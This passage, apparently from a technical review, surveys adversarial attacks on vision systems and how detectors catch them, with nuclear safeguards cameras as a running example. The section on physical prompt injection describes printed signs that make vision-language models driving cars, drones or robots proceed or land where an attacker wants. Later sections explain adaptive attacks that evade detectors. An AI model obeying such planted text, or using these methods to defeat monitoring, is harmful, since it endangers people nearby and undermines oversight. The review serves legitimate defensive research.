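This matters for attacks that work well only at some distances. In a white-box test against a public detector, one of the three attacks almost always hid a stop sign beyond 20 metres, but did so only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. It succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, but Wang and colleagues estimated that it would hide the sign from a car with memory 6.6% of the time. Their formula multiplies the probabilities as if each moment were independent. But the light and the print stay the same throughout an approach, so successes probably cluster, and the true rate may be somewhat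 higher.

Memory cannot fully explain the results, though, because the car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the one car the attacks fooled had it. The difference between the cars' unknown models and the public detectors used to design the attacks probably matters at least as much.

The test conditions also favoured the cars in one respect, because a slower approach gives a car more chances to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it includes all sales of five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands.

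The low success rate is good evidence that published hiding attacks do not work on most cars, but it is not evidence about fake signs, which the researchers did not test on the cars. For one published method, they estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear, against a system with memory and an unfamiliar model.

### Words that the model reads

Ordinary writing can mislead some models, including CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers and labels an image with the text whose numbers match best. Words inside the picture affect the match, so an object with a handwritten label may be classified as whatever the label names. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites a test of 99 models that combine vision and language, in which handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage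 points on average.

In their own experiment, Iranmanesh and Liu had a simulated household robot fetch an object and put it somewhere else. They placed stickers bearing the name of the requested object around the rooms, and the attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials. In some trials, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. Memory helped the attacker here, as it did with fake road signs, because the robot stored the false label in its map of the room and kept using it after the sticker was out of view.

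The 67.8% applies to a modified robot in selected trials, not to household robots in general. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot because its original object detector was not vulnerable to the attack. They also kept only the 59 of 1,199 trials in which they could clearly attribute any failure to the sticker, partly because the robot seldom completed its task even without an attack.

Large vision-language models can process text in images, so a printed sign in the scene can give them instructions, a form of prompt injection. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly output a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases. With a printed sign telling the car to proceed, the rate rose to 87.8% when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5% when it was at the side. For InternVL, a smaller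 open model, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with it at the side. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that the car might collide with something, followed by the sign as a reason to think it safe to continue.

The wording of these signs mattered more than their colours. In a simulated task where a drone had to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words worked 6.3% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time, and optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. Signs optimised for a single image worked 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. Signs optimised over several images worked about 71% of the time on new ones, for the same reason that expectation over transformation works.

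Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, drove a camera vehicle through an office, a building and an outdoor area. Their printed instructions misled six models in 80–98% of navigation tests. They describe the attack as highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but their detailed results show that it worked less well at steep angles and long distances.

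| Condition | Success against GPT-4o | Range over all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 98% | 61–100% |
| Night | 95% | 55–97% |
| 1 metre away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 3 metres away | 82% | 50–89% |
| 5 metres away | 36% | 5–36% |
| Viewed from 45° | 69% | 53–82% |
| Viewed from 60° | 12% | 3–31% |
| Strong blur | 30% | 25–55% |

The attack mostly fails when the model cannot read the words. This seriously limits it against a stationary camera, but a vehicle driving towards a sign will eventually get close enough for the model to read it. A larger sign also helps. Unlike a sticker designed for a particular detector, writing does not depend on the details of one network, which helps explain why the same approach worked on models from several companies.

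Both physical experiments used small research vehicles and models that are now several generations old. It is hard to say whether newer models are safer. Developers may have trained them to distrust text in a scene, but the newer models probably also read that text better, and both teams linked poor reading to less successful attacks. In Ling and colleagues' simulations, a model that read text in images poorly followed the instructions in only 16–35% of cases.

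Other recent work also doesn't show whether attacks on research systems work on products. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares driving systems built on vision-language models in a simulator. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long. Such an attack could be dangerous even if the final answer is correct, because a moving robot has to decide in time.

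The most effective defence Ling and colleagues tried was to find and mask all text in the image before passing it to the model. Software that only looks for fuel casks could probably use this defence, but a vehicle cannot because it has to read road signs.

### Attacks that people can see

Most physical attacks are visible, so they suit an attacker who expects no one to look or whose pattern will seem harmless. A garish shirt attracts little suspicion in a crowd, and people may take stickers on a road sign for vandalism. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines stickers to the edge of a sign, away from the number or arrow that drivers look at, to make them less noticeable.

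Written instructions are harder to disguise as decoration, because bystanders can read them. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked on GPT-4o, which might help an attacker in a place where few people can read those languages. An attacker who needs only a moment can use a removable display, then take the evidence away.

A facility operator trying to fool a nuclear safeguards camera would face far easier conditions than someone trying to fool a passing car. The camera is normally fixed, so the operator would know its distance and angle and could design a pattern for that one view. The operator also controls much of the lighting and can move objects around the room. But the pattern would have to hide a cask in nearly every frame of a long transfer, against a model that the operator has probably never seen.

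Even if the software cleared the footage, the recording would remain. An inspector who reviewed it later, perhaps because another record did not match, would see both the cask and the pattern on it.

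## How do detectors tell an altered image from an ordinary one?

An altered image may look normal even under close inspection, so researchers have developed automated detectors, which are separate tests that try to tell altered images from ordinary ones. A detector doesn't change the classifier, so it avoids the loss of accuracy on ordinary images that comes with adversarial training. But someone still has to examine each flagged image, reject it, or find the original.

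### Rates and curves

Most detectors give each image a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of altered images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a detector that flagged every image would have a true-positive rate of 100%, so a high true-positive rate means little without a low false-positive rate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that its detectors caught at least 98.8% of altered ImageNet photographs, but at the largest change tested it reports only that the false-positive rate was below 55%.

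Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve (AUC). This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Suppose two altered images score 0.9 and 0.6, and three ordinary images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The altered image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

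*GraphRectify* (2026) uses AUC as its main measure because it reflects how well a detector ranks images, regardless of the threshold. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still have a serious problem at that threshold. If 1% of ordinary images score higher than every altered image and the other 99% score lower, the AUC is 0.99, yet the detector can't catch any altered images without also flagging 1% of the ordinary ones. For this reason, *NeuroTrace* (2026) also reports the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

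### Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Adversarial changes usually depend on exact pixel values, while the content of a photograph survives rougher treatment. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses this difference. The classifier processes the image and then a simplified copy, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities:

score = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

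p₁ is the probability of the first class for the original image, and q₁ is its probability for the copy. The score is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 2 if all the probability moves from one class to another. For example, if the probability of a cask rises from 0.1 to 0.8 after simplification, the probability of no cask falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the score is 1.4.

The best way to simplify an image depends on the attack. Rounding every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white removes a change of 0.3 wherever the original brightness was below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding does not remove an attack that changes a few pixels drastically, but a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, often does. Since operators don't know which attack to expect, the detector simplifies the image in several ways and uses the highest score.

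The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the ordinary images used for calibration exceeded it. The best combinations then caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, with roughly 50 test images per attack, the detector caught every image made with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method but only 20.8% of those from the one-step gradient attack. This is probably because the L2 method looks for the smallest change that works, which simplifying the image easily undoes, while the one-step attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed.

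Feature squeezing needs no altered images for calibration, but it takes more computation in use. With three simplified copies, the classifier runs four times per image. A median filter applied on its own lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%. The detector avoids this loss by using the copies only for comparison and keeping the original prediction for images it doesn't flag.

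### Frequency statistics

Other detectors examine the image without running the classifier. Farley and Katinas used the Fourier transform in this way to check pictures of uranium cylinders. The transform gives the strength (magnitude) and position (phase) of each wave pattern in an image. *SpectralDefense* (2021) observes that small attacks look random among the pixels and differ from image to image, but change the magnitudes and phases systematically. It trains one detector on the magnitudes and another on the phases.

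*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple classifiers trained on the magnitudes of images' Fourier transforms could detect images altered by AutoAttack with high accuracy. An operator with access to the network can apply the same method to its feature maps, the grids of numbers that its intermediate layers produce.

Frequency detectors take little compute to run, but the developer needs altered images to train them. Checking only for unusually strong fine patterns (high frequencies) would not be enough. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) notes, citing earlier research, that adversarial changes are not confined to high frequencies. Compression and resizing also affect an image's frequencies, so the ordinary training images should come from the cameras and file formats that the operator uses. Otherwise,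 the detector may learn to flag images just because different software processed them.

### Distance from normal data

A network turns an image into a new list of numbers at each layer, and in the later layers images of the same class tend to have similar lists. An attack that makes the network miss a cask moves the picture's list toward those of pictures without casks, but the altered list may still differ from the lists of real examples of that class. Distance-based detectors measure how large that difference is.

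*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies:

D² = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

f(x) is the image's list of numbers at some layer, μ is the average list for a class, and Σ describes how the numbers vary and move together in ordinary images. If one number typically varies by 10 and another, unrelated one by 1, a departure of 5 adds 0.25 to D² in the first case and 25 in the second. The averages and Σ take little time to compute, but the developer needs the training images and access to the network's internals.

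Average distances can miss differences in how an image's neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, gave an example of two points, one normal and one adversarial, that had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance. They proposed measuring how quickly neighbours accumulate as the search moves outward. Doubling the radius doubles the number of evenly spread points on a line, but multiplies it by four on a plane and by eight in a solid. The rate of growth therefore indicates in how many independent directions the data spread out around a point:

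LID = −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The values r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest normal images, in increasing order. If four neighbours lie at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. At distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is 5.8, because the other neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one.

Ma and colleagues argued that altered images should have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because real photographs vary in a limited number of ways, while an attacker can change every pixel. Those changes move the image slightly away from real ones and into a region with neighbours of several kinds. They calculated LID at every layer of a network and trained a simple classifier on the results. On CIFAR-10, the classifier detected images altered by Carlini and Wagner's method with an AUC of 0.989, but its AUC for the one-step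 attack was only 0.824. To save computing time, they compared each image with a random batch of 100 normal images instead of the whole training set.

Training on the one-step attack alone still gave AUCs of 0.82 to 0.93 against four other attacks. A rival detector generalised much worse. It measured how much the network's outputs varied when random parts were switched off, on the assumption that outputs would be less stable for altered images. Its AUC was 0.027, far worse than guessing, against an attack that continued well past the point where the label changed. Ma and colleagues suggest that the network's outputs were even more stable for these images than for ordinary ones, so the detector ranked them the wrong way round.

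Some detectors still use nearest-neighbour methods. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.982 for projected gradient descent and 0.972 for AutoAttack. The AUCs are lower for the one-step attack (0.880) and for Square Attack (0.888), which queries the model instead of using gradients.

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, round an image's pixel values to nearby prime numbers, using a secret bit to decide whether 0.38, for example, becomes 0.37 or 0.41. They then compare the rounded copy's neighbours among other rounded images with the original image's neighbours inside the network. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the network, altered images produce a mismatch between the two sets of neighbours. At the resolution they discuss, the rounding itself absorbs changes of at most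 about 0.0018, less than half a brightness step, but they argue that larger changes still produce a mismatch. They say that earlier detectors lack such guarantees and that attackers who know how those detectors work routinely get past them.

### A second trained network

Developers can also train a second network to tell ordinary images from altered ones, so that they don't have to choose the features themselves. Some attach it to a middle layer of the classifier, while others give it the image directly. Training takes many altered images, and as *Feature Squeezing* warns, the second network may learn to recognise only the attacks used to make them. It is therefore better to test the network on attacks that were absent from training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, trained a detector on images altered by projected gradient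 descent and tested it on four other attacks without retraining.

In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared five trained detectors on cancer images. They used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans, and trained a classifier on each set to detect malignancy. A projected gradient descent attack that changed each pixel by at most ε = 0.004, about one brightness step, cut accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on MRI.

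Two of the detectors, ResNet and DenseNet, were complete neural networks. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features extracted by a DenseNet. Joel and colleagues trained all five on images altered with an iterative version of the one-step attack, then tested them on that attack and two others. The table shows each detector's accuracy on ordinary and altered images combined when the attack was projected gradient descent with ε = 0.004.

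| Detector | CT | Mammograms | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

The test sets combined ordinary images with altered versions of them, so guessing would score about 50%. The two complete networks were almost perfect on CT and mammograms, but no detector was best in every case. On MRI images altered by the one-step attack at ε = 0.004, ResNet scored 73.3%, while the random forest scored 96.5%. Doubling ε to 0.008 made detection easier in nearly every case. For example, DenseNet's score on the MRI images in the table rose to 93.5%.

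Joel and colleagues found that very small changes could escape detection but were also less likely to alter the diagnosis. Training the detector on smaller changes helped only until the changes became too faint for it to learn. They also noted that altered medical images are easier to detect than other altered images, so detection may work less well on surveillance footage. They designed the attacks to fool only the cancer classifier, not the detectors.

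Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on an equal mix of ordinary and altered images. Without a defence, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time. Removing images that ResNet flagged raised this to 75.63% on CT, 76.43% on mammograms and 74.07% on MRI, while adversarial training gave 75.76%, 66.61% and 87.88%. The detection figures count wrongly removed ordinary images as errors but leave out correctly removed altered images, even though those patients still need a diagnosis. The researchers concluded that neither defence gives full protection and that clinicians should closely supervise such systems.

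### Power use

An altered image can also change how much power a device draws. The image produces unusual activity inside the network, and a chip draws slightly different amounts of current when it processes different numbers. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses this to detect attacks on small models running on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in sensors and appliances. The owner of such a device may have bought the model as a sealed program and be unable to inspect its internals, but can still measure the power it draws.

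Paul and Zuzak put a resistor in the supply line and recorded the voltage across it while the model ran its final layer, then filtered out most of the noise. Their detector, AdvScan, compares this power trace with one from an ordinary input of the class the model predicted. For example, if someone alters a picture of a 0 so that the model reads it as a 6, AdvScan compares its trace with that of a real 6. A statistical test then checks whether the similarity is unusually low compared with that of about 100 ordinary inputs of the class. AdvScan raises an alarm if similarity that low would be expected less than once in 100,000 ordinary inputs.

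The researchers tested AdvScan on two microcontrollers with 318,400 ordinary and altered inputs, using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and spoken commands. It missed 40 altered inputs and raised no false alarms. However, the ordinary inputs came from standard datasets, so it is unclear how many false alarms AdvScan would raise on foggy or badly lit scenes, which may also produce unusual activity in the network.

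With the check running on the device, a prediction took about 2.6 milliseconds, compared with just under 1 millisecond without it. Sending the recording to another chip raised the total to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection. The operator has to record new reference traces for every model and type of chip, and again as the hardware ages. An alarm may also mean the chip is faulty. Measuring one model's power use would presumably be much harder on a shared server running many programs at once.

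Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detection threshold and shrinks the change until AdvScan stops flagging the input. In all 500 runs of each attack, the model had returned to the correct answer by that point, so shrinking a standard attack is not enough to fool the model undetected. But they did not test an attacker who searches for a change that makes the final layer behave as it does for a real image of the wrong class, which is the more obvious way to avoid this detector.

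### Detecting the search

An attacker without access to a model's internals may have to submit tens of thousands of nearly identical images before finding one that fools it. Stateful detection compares each submission with earlier ones to spot this search, and can raise an alarm before the attacker succeeds.

The earlier system Blacklight stores short fingerprints of pieces of each image and flags a new image if too many of its fingerprints match stored ones. But ordinary consecutive frames from a fixed camera also match, so Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second test in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their system groups similar images, using random rounding to make the comparison harder to predict. Once a group has at least 15 images, the system checks how the probability of the first image's predicted class changes over time. This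 probability tends to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each image based on the classifier's earlier answers. The researchers expected it to vary without a pattern in ordinary footage.

They hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera stills, and repeated this with five attacks. The table gives the average rates.

| System | CIFAR-10: attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10: ordinary images flagged | ImageNet: attack queries flagged | ImageNet: ordinary images flagged |
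|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but rates defined that way would add up to 100%, and these don't. The column headings therefore use the usual definitions. With those definitions, a 6% false-alarm rate on 7,000 ordinary images means about 420 false alarms alongside 50 attack queries. In a separate test on whole sequences, the system flagged all 100 attacks and none of 300 ordinary sequences, including 100 made of successive camera stills. Slow events might be harder to handle. As a crane gradually lowers a cask out of view, the estimated probability that the image shows a cask may drift much as it does during an attack.

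Lee and colleagues also tested their similarity check against OARS, an adaptive attack published in 2023. OARS first probes the defence to find how much random noise keeps similar queries from being flagged, then adds that much noise to the queries of an existing attack. The researchers ran two versions of OARS on 20 images from each dataset, with a limit of 50,000 queries per image, and neither succeeded against their system. Against Blacklight, the two versions succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet images, but on none of the CIFAR-10 images.

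Lee and colleagues concluded that their method is robust to OARS, because the noise needed to avoid detection ruins the attack. They acknowledged that an attack with more queries might still succeed. They were somewhat inconsistent about the outcome, reporting a success rate of zero in the results but writing in the discussion that OARS does produce adversarial examples, with too much noise to be useful. Zero successes in only 20 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The test covered only the similarity check, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who tries to disguise the drift in probabilities.

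Stateful detection requires modest computing resources. Processing about 30,000 queries took 2.5 minutes for ImageNet, and storage came to roughly 25 megabytes. To limit resource use, the system discards groups that have received no new images for some time, so an attacker might avoid detection by spreading the queries over a longer period. Stateful detection also cannot catch someone who develops the image on a substitute model and submits it once, as a nuclear operator would probably have to.

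### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an operator screens a million images, of which 100 are altered, using a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 95 of the altered images, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 unaltered ones, or about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours to check them all.

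The 5% false-positive rate that *Feature Squeezing* allowed would produce about 50,000 false alarms in a million images. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Measuring such a low rate takes a large test. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no false alarms on n ordinary images, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A detector that raises none on 1,000 ordinary images could therefore still have a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in a million images.

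Applying a second detector to the flagged images could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 altered images and 100 ordinary ones would remain flagged. However, an unusual but genuine photograph may well trigger both detectors, so false alarms would probably fall by less.

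## Why do detectors that pass their own tests fail against an informed attacker?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector also tries to keep the detector's score below the threshold. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), such an adaptive attack must come after the developer has completely specified the defence. If the developer then changes the detector, the new version needs a new attack.

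The 1,000-pixel classifier shows why the second aim may add little difficulty for the attacker. Suppose the operator adds a detector that, like the classifier, multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold, and the picture of the cask scores 0.03 below that threshold. The original attack changes every pixel by 0.02 and lowers the classifier's score from 0.6 to 0.4. If 600 of those changes raise the detector's score and 400 lower it, the score rises by 200 × 0.0002 = 0.04, and the detector flags the image. But the attacker can leave unchanged 200 of the 600 pixels that would raise the detector's score. That score then stays the same, and the classifier's score still falls by 800 × 0.0002 = 0.16, to 0.44, which is low enough to hide the cask.

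Real detectors are more complicated than this, but most reduce an image to a single score, and the attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values.

### One search with two aims

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, added a penalty for detection to their own earlier attack:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ f(x′) + g(x′) ]

As before, f is positive until the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label. The new term is g(x′) = max(s(x′) − τ, 0), where s is the detector's score and τ is the level the attacker wants to stay under. It falls to zero once the score is low enough for the image to pass as ordinary. Against one detector, the attackers set τ so that the altered image scored as more typical than half of the training images. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until the detector accepted it.

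With a fixed perturbation budget, the attacker can instead look for the change δ that does best on both aims:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, D is large when the detector flags the image, and λ sets how much weight D gets. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector flags it. The image gets past the detector when λ is too large, but the classifier still labels it correctly.

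Both searches follow gradients, so they can stall if the detector's score is flat, jumps suddenly or varies at random, even when some images would evade the detector. A stalled search produces the same results as a search against a strong detector.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who has its exact parameters, and one who knows how the developer trained it but has neither the detector nor its training images.

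Even against an attacker unaware of them, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, partly because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. For example, a network attached to the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks such as the one-step method. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images altered by their own attack, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

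Attackers with full knowledge of the detectors got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows four of the ten.

| What the detector examines | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The image, through an extra "altered" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Every attack succeeded, with changes 10% larger |
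| The classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Attack succeeded with changes 34% larger, still invisible |
| How closely the last layer's output resembles those of training images | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | On MNIST, attack succeeded with changes 86% larger, which began to show |
| How much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Still caught 60% at the first attempt, then failed against a redesigned attack |

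The last row shows that an adaptive test can overrate a detector. The first attempt used much the same penalty that had beaten other detectors, but it failed, and a less persistent team might have reported that the detector withstood an informed attacker. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the way the penalty's size varied, which left the search with no workable value of c. They found that the most obvious penalty often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

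Another detector relied on a quirk of its test images. It used principal component analysis, which re-expresses images as combinations of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Altered digits contained unusually strong traces of the patterns that vary least. On MNIST, those patterns consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but are slightly brightened by standard attacks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Even on MNIST, an attacker could presumably avoid detection by leaving the border alone.

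Carlini and Wagner advised developers to test a detector first against a strong standard attack, then against an attack designed for that detector. If only the second attack succeeded, they advised testing against an attacker with partial knowledge as well. They also warned against relying on MNIST alone, and published their code so that others could repeat the attacks.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

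By 2020, researchers generally accepted adaptive attacks as the standard test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) then described attacks that got past thirteen defences recently published at three leading machine learning conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. The thirteen illustrate a range of strategies, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. But it shows that a developer's adaptive test is, on its own, weak evidence that a defence works.

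No single method would have beaten all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. A fixed combination such as AutoAttack therefore cannot replace them. Incentives probably matter too, because a developer who fails to break their own detector can publish that result and has little reason to spend another month trying.

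### Turning a detector into a classifier

An outsider may need weeks to attack a new detector properly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a quicker way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. He proves that a detector robust at distance ε could be used to build a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

"Robust" has a strict meaning here. The detector and classifier together must accept the original image x and label it correctly. They must also either reject or correctly label every image within ε of x. The new classifier then handles an incoming image z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x, as follows:

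1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, use the label it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of z. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector rejects every misclassified image within that distance, so the label is always correct. So whenever the detector is robust on an image at ε, the new classifier is robust on it at ε/2.

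Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The second step makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and within 4/255 each can take up to nine values, so the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. No known shortcut reliably finds an accepted image when the detector is a neural network. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε that rejects any image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, but this detector is equally impractical.

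The impractical classifier is still informative because it needs no training images beyond those the detector used. Researchers know of no way to make a model more robust just by using more computing time, and several results suggest that a lack of training data is what limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but much less on new ones. If a detector's results imply a classifier far more robust than any known, either its developers have made a breakthrough in robust classification or the results are wrong.

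Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. To get a cautious estimate of each detector's claimed accuracy under attack, he subtracted its false alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. He then compared the result with the accuracy of leading robust classifiers at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a better classifier than any he knew of. The previous section discussed three of those 12.

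| Detector | Test images and ε | Claimed accuracy with the detector, at ε | Leading classifier, at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, L2 size of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 size of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Classifiers have improved since, but not enough to make every claim plausible. The Mahalanobis result implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255, while the best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% at the easier limit of 8/255.

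The gap most likely arose because most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. A few had tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak. One reported good detection on MNIST digits even when an attacker could change an image by more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Such an attacker could often submit a real image of a different digit, which no detector could correctly call altered.

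The proof does not show that any particular detector fails, and it does not rule out a fast and robust detector, which could exist even if nobody can run the classifier it implies. The factor of two is also a real gain for defenders. Among defences with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, one classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and one detector has 37% at 8/255, almost exactly as the proof would suggest. The argument doesn't cover patches, because their usual measure of size lacks the distance property used in the proof. It also doesn't apply directly to detectors that judge a whole batch of images, because it assumes one decision per image.

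### Four detectors from 2026

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a batch detector, which compares a group of recent images with a reference set of clean ones and tests whether they differ more than chance would explain. Carlini and Wagner had tested an earlier method of this kind, which failed to detect their altered images even in a set of 10,000. That method mainly compares averages, while USAD compares how widely the images' internal features are spread and how much those features shift when it adds random noise.

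With batches of 10 altered CIFAR-10 images and ε = 4/255, USAD flagged every batch made with an ordinary projected gradient descent attack. When the attack also minimised USAD's own statistic, the detection rate fell to 81.8% with 10 images, but was 99.8% with 20 and 100% with 30. The spread measure alone fell from 100% to 18.6% with 10 images. Combining spread with sensitivity to noise seems to have helped because the attacker could suppress the spread more easily.

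These results favour the defender when the attacker sends many altered images together. In a separate test with the ordinary attack, 10 altered images among 40 clean ones triggered an alarm only 35% of the time. A single altered image would presumably be nearly undetectable. USAD also allows false alarms on up to 5% of clean batches, or as many as 5,000 false alarms if an operator screens a million clean images in groups of 10.

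*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies distance-based detection to models that process images and text together, such as CLIP. Against ordinary image attacks on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the average distance to an image's nearest neighbours gave AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 across four models. An attack that also reduced this distance cut the AUCs to between 0.51 and 0.68, in some cases little better than guessing. Local intrinsic dimensionality did better on three of the models, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.84, but on one version of CLIP its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.32, meaning that the detector usually rated altered images as more normal than unaltered ones.

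Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still describe GeoDetect as robust to this attack, which is hard to reconcile with the nearest-neighbour results. They also call it robust to a second attack, which alternates between the two aims. The first attack also seems weaker than it could be. It used a single fixed weight for the detector's score, and in some tests the detector did better against the informed attack than against the ordinary one. On one model, the AUC for local intrinsic dimensionality rose from 0.74 to 0.90. An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead, so a well-designed test should not produce this result. Different detector settings in the two tests may explain part of the difference.

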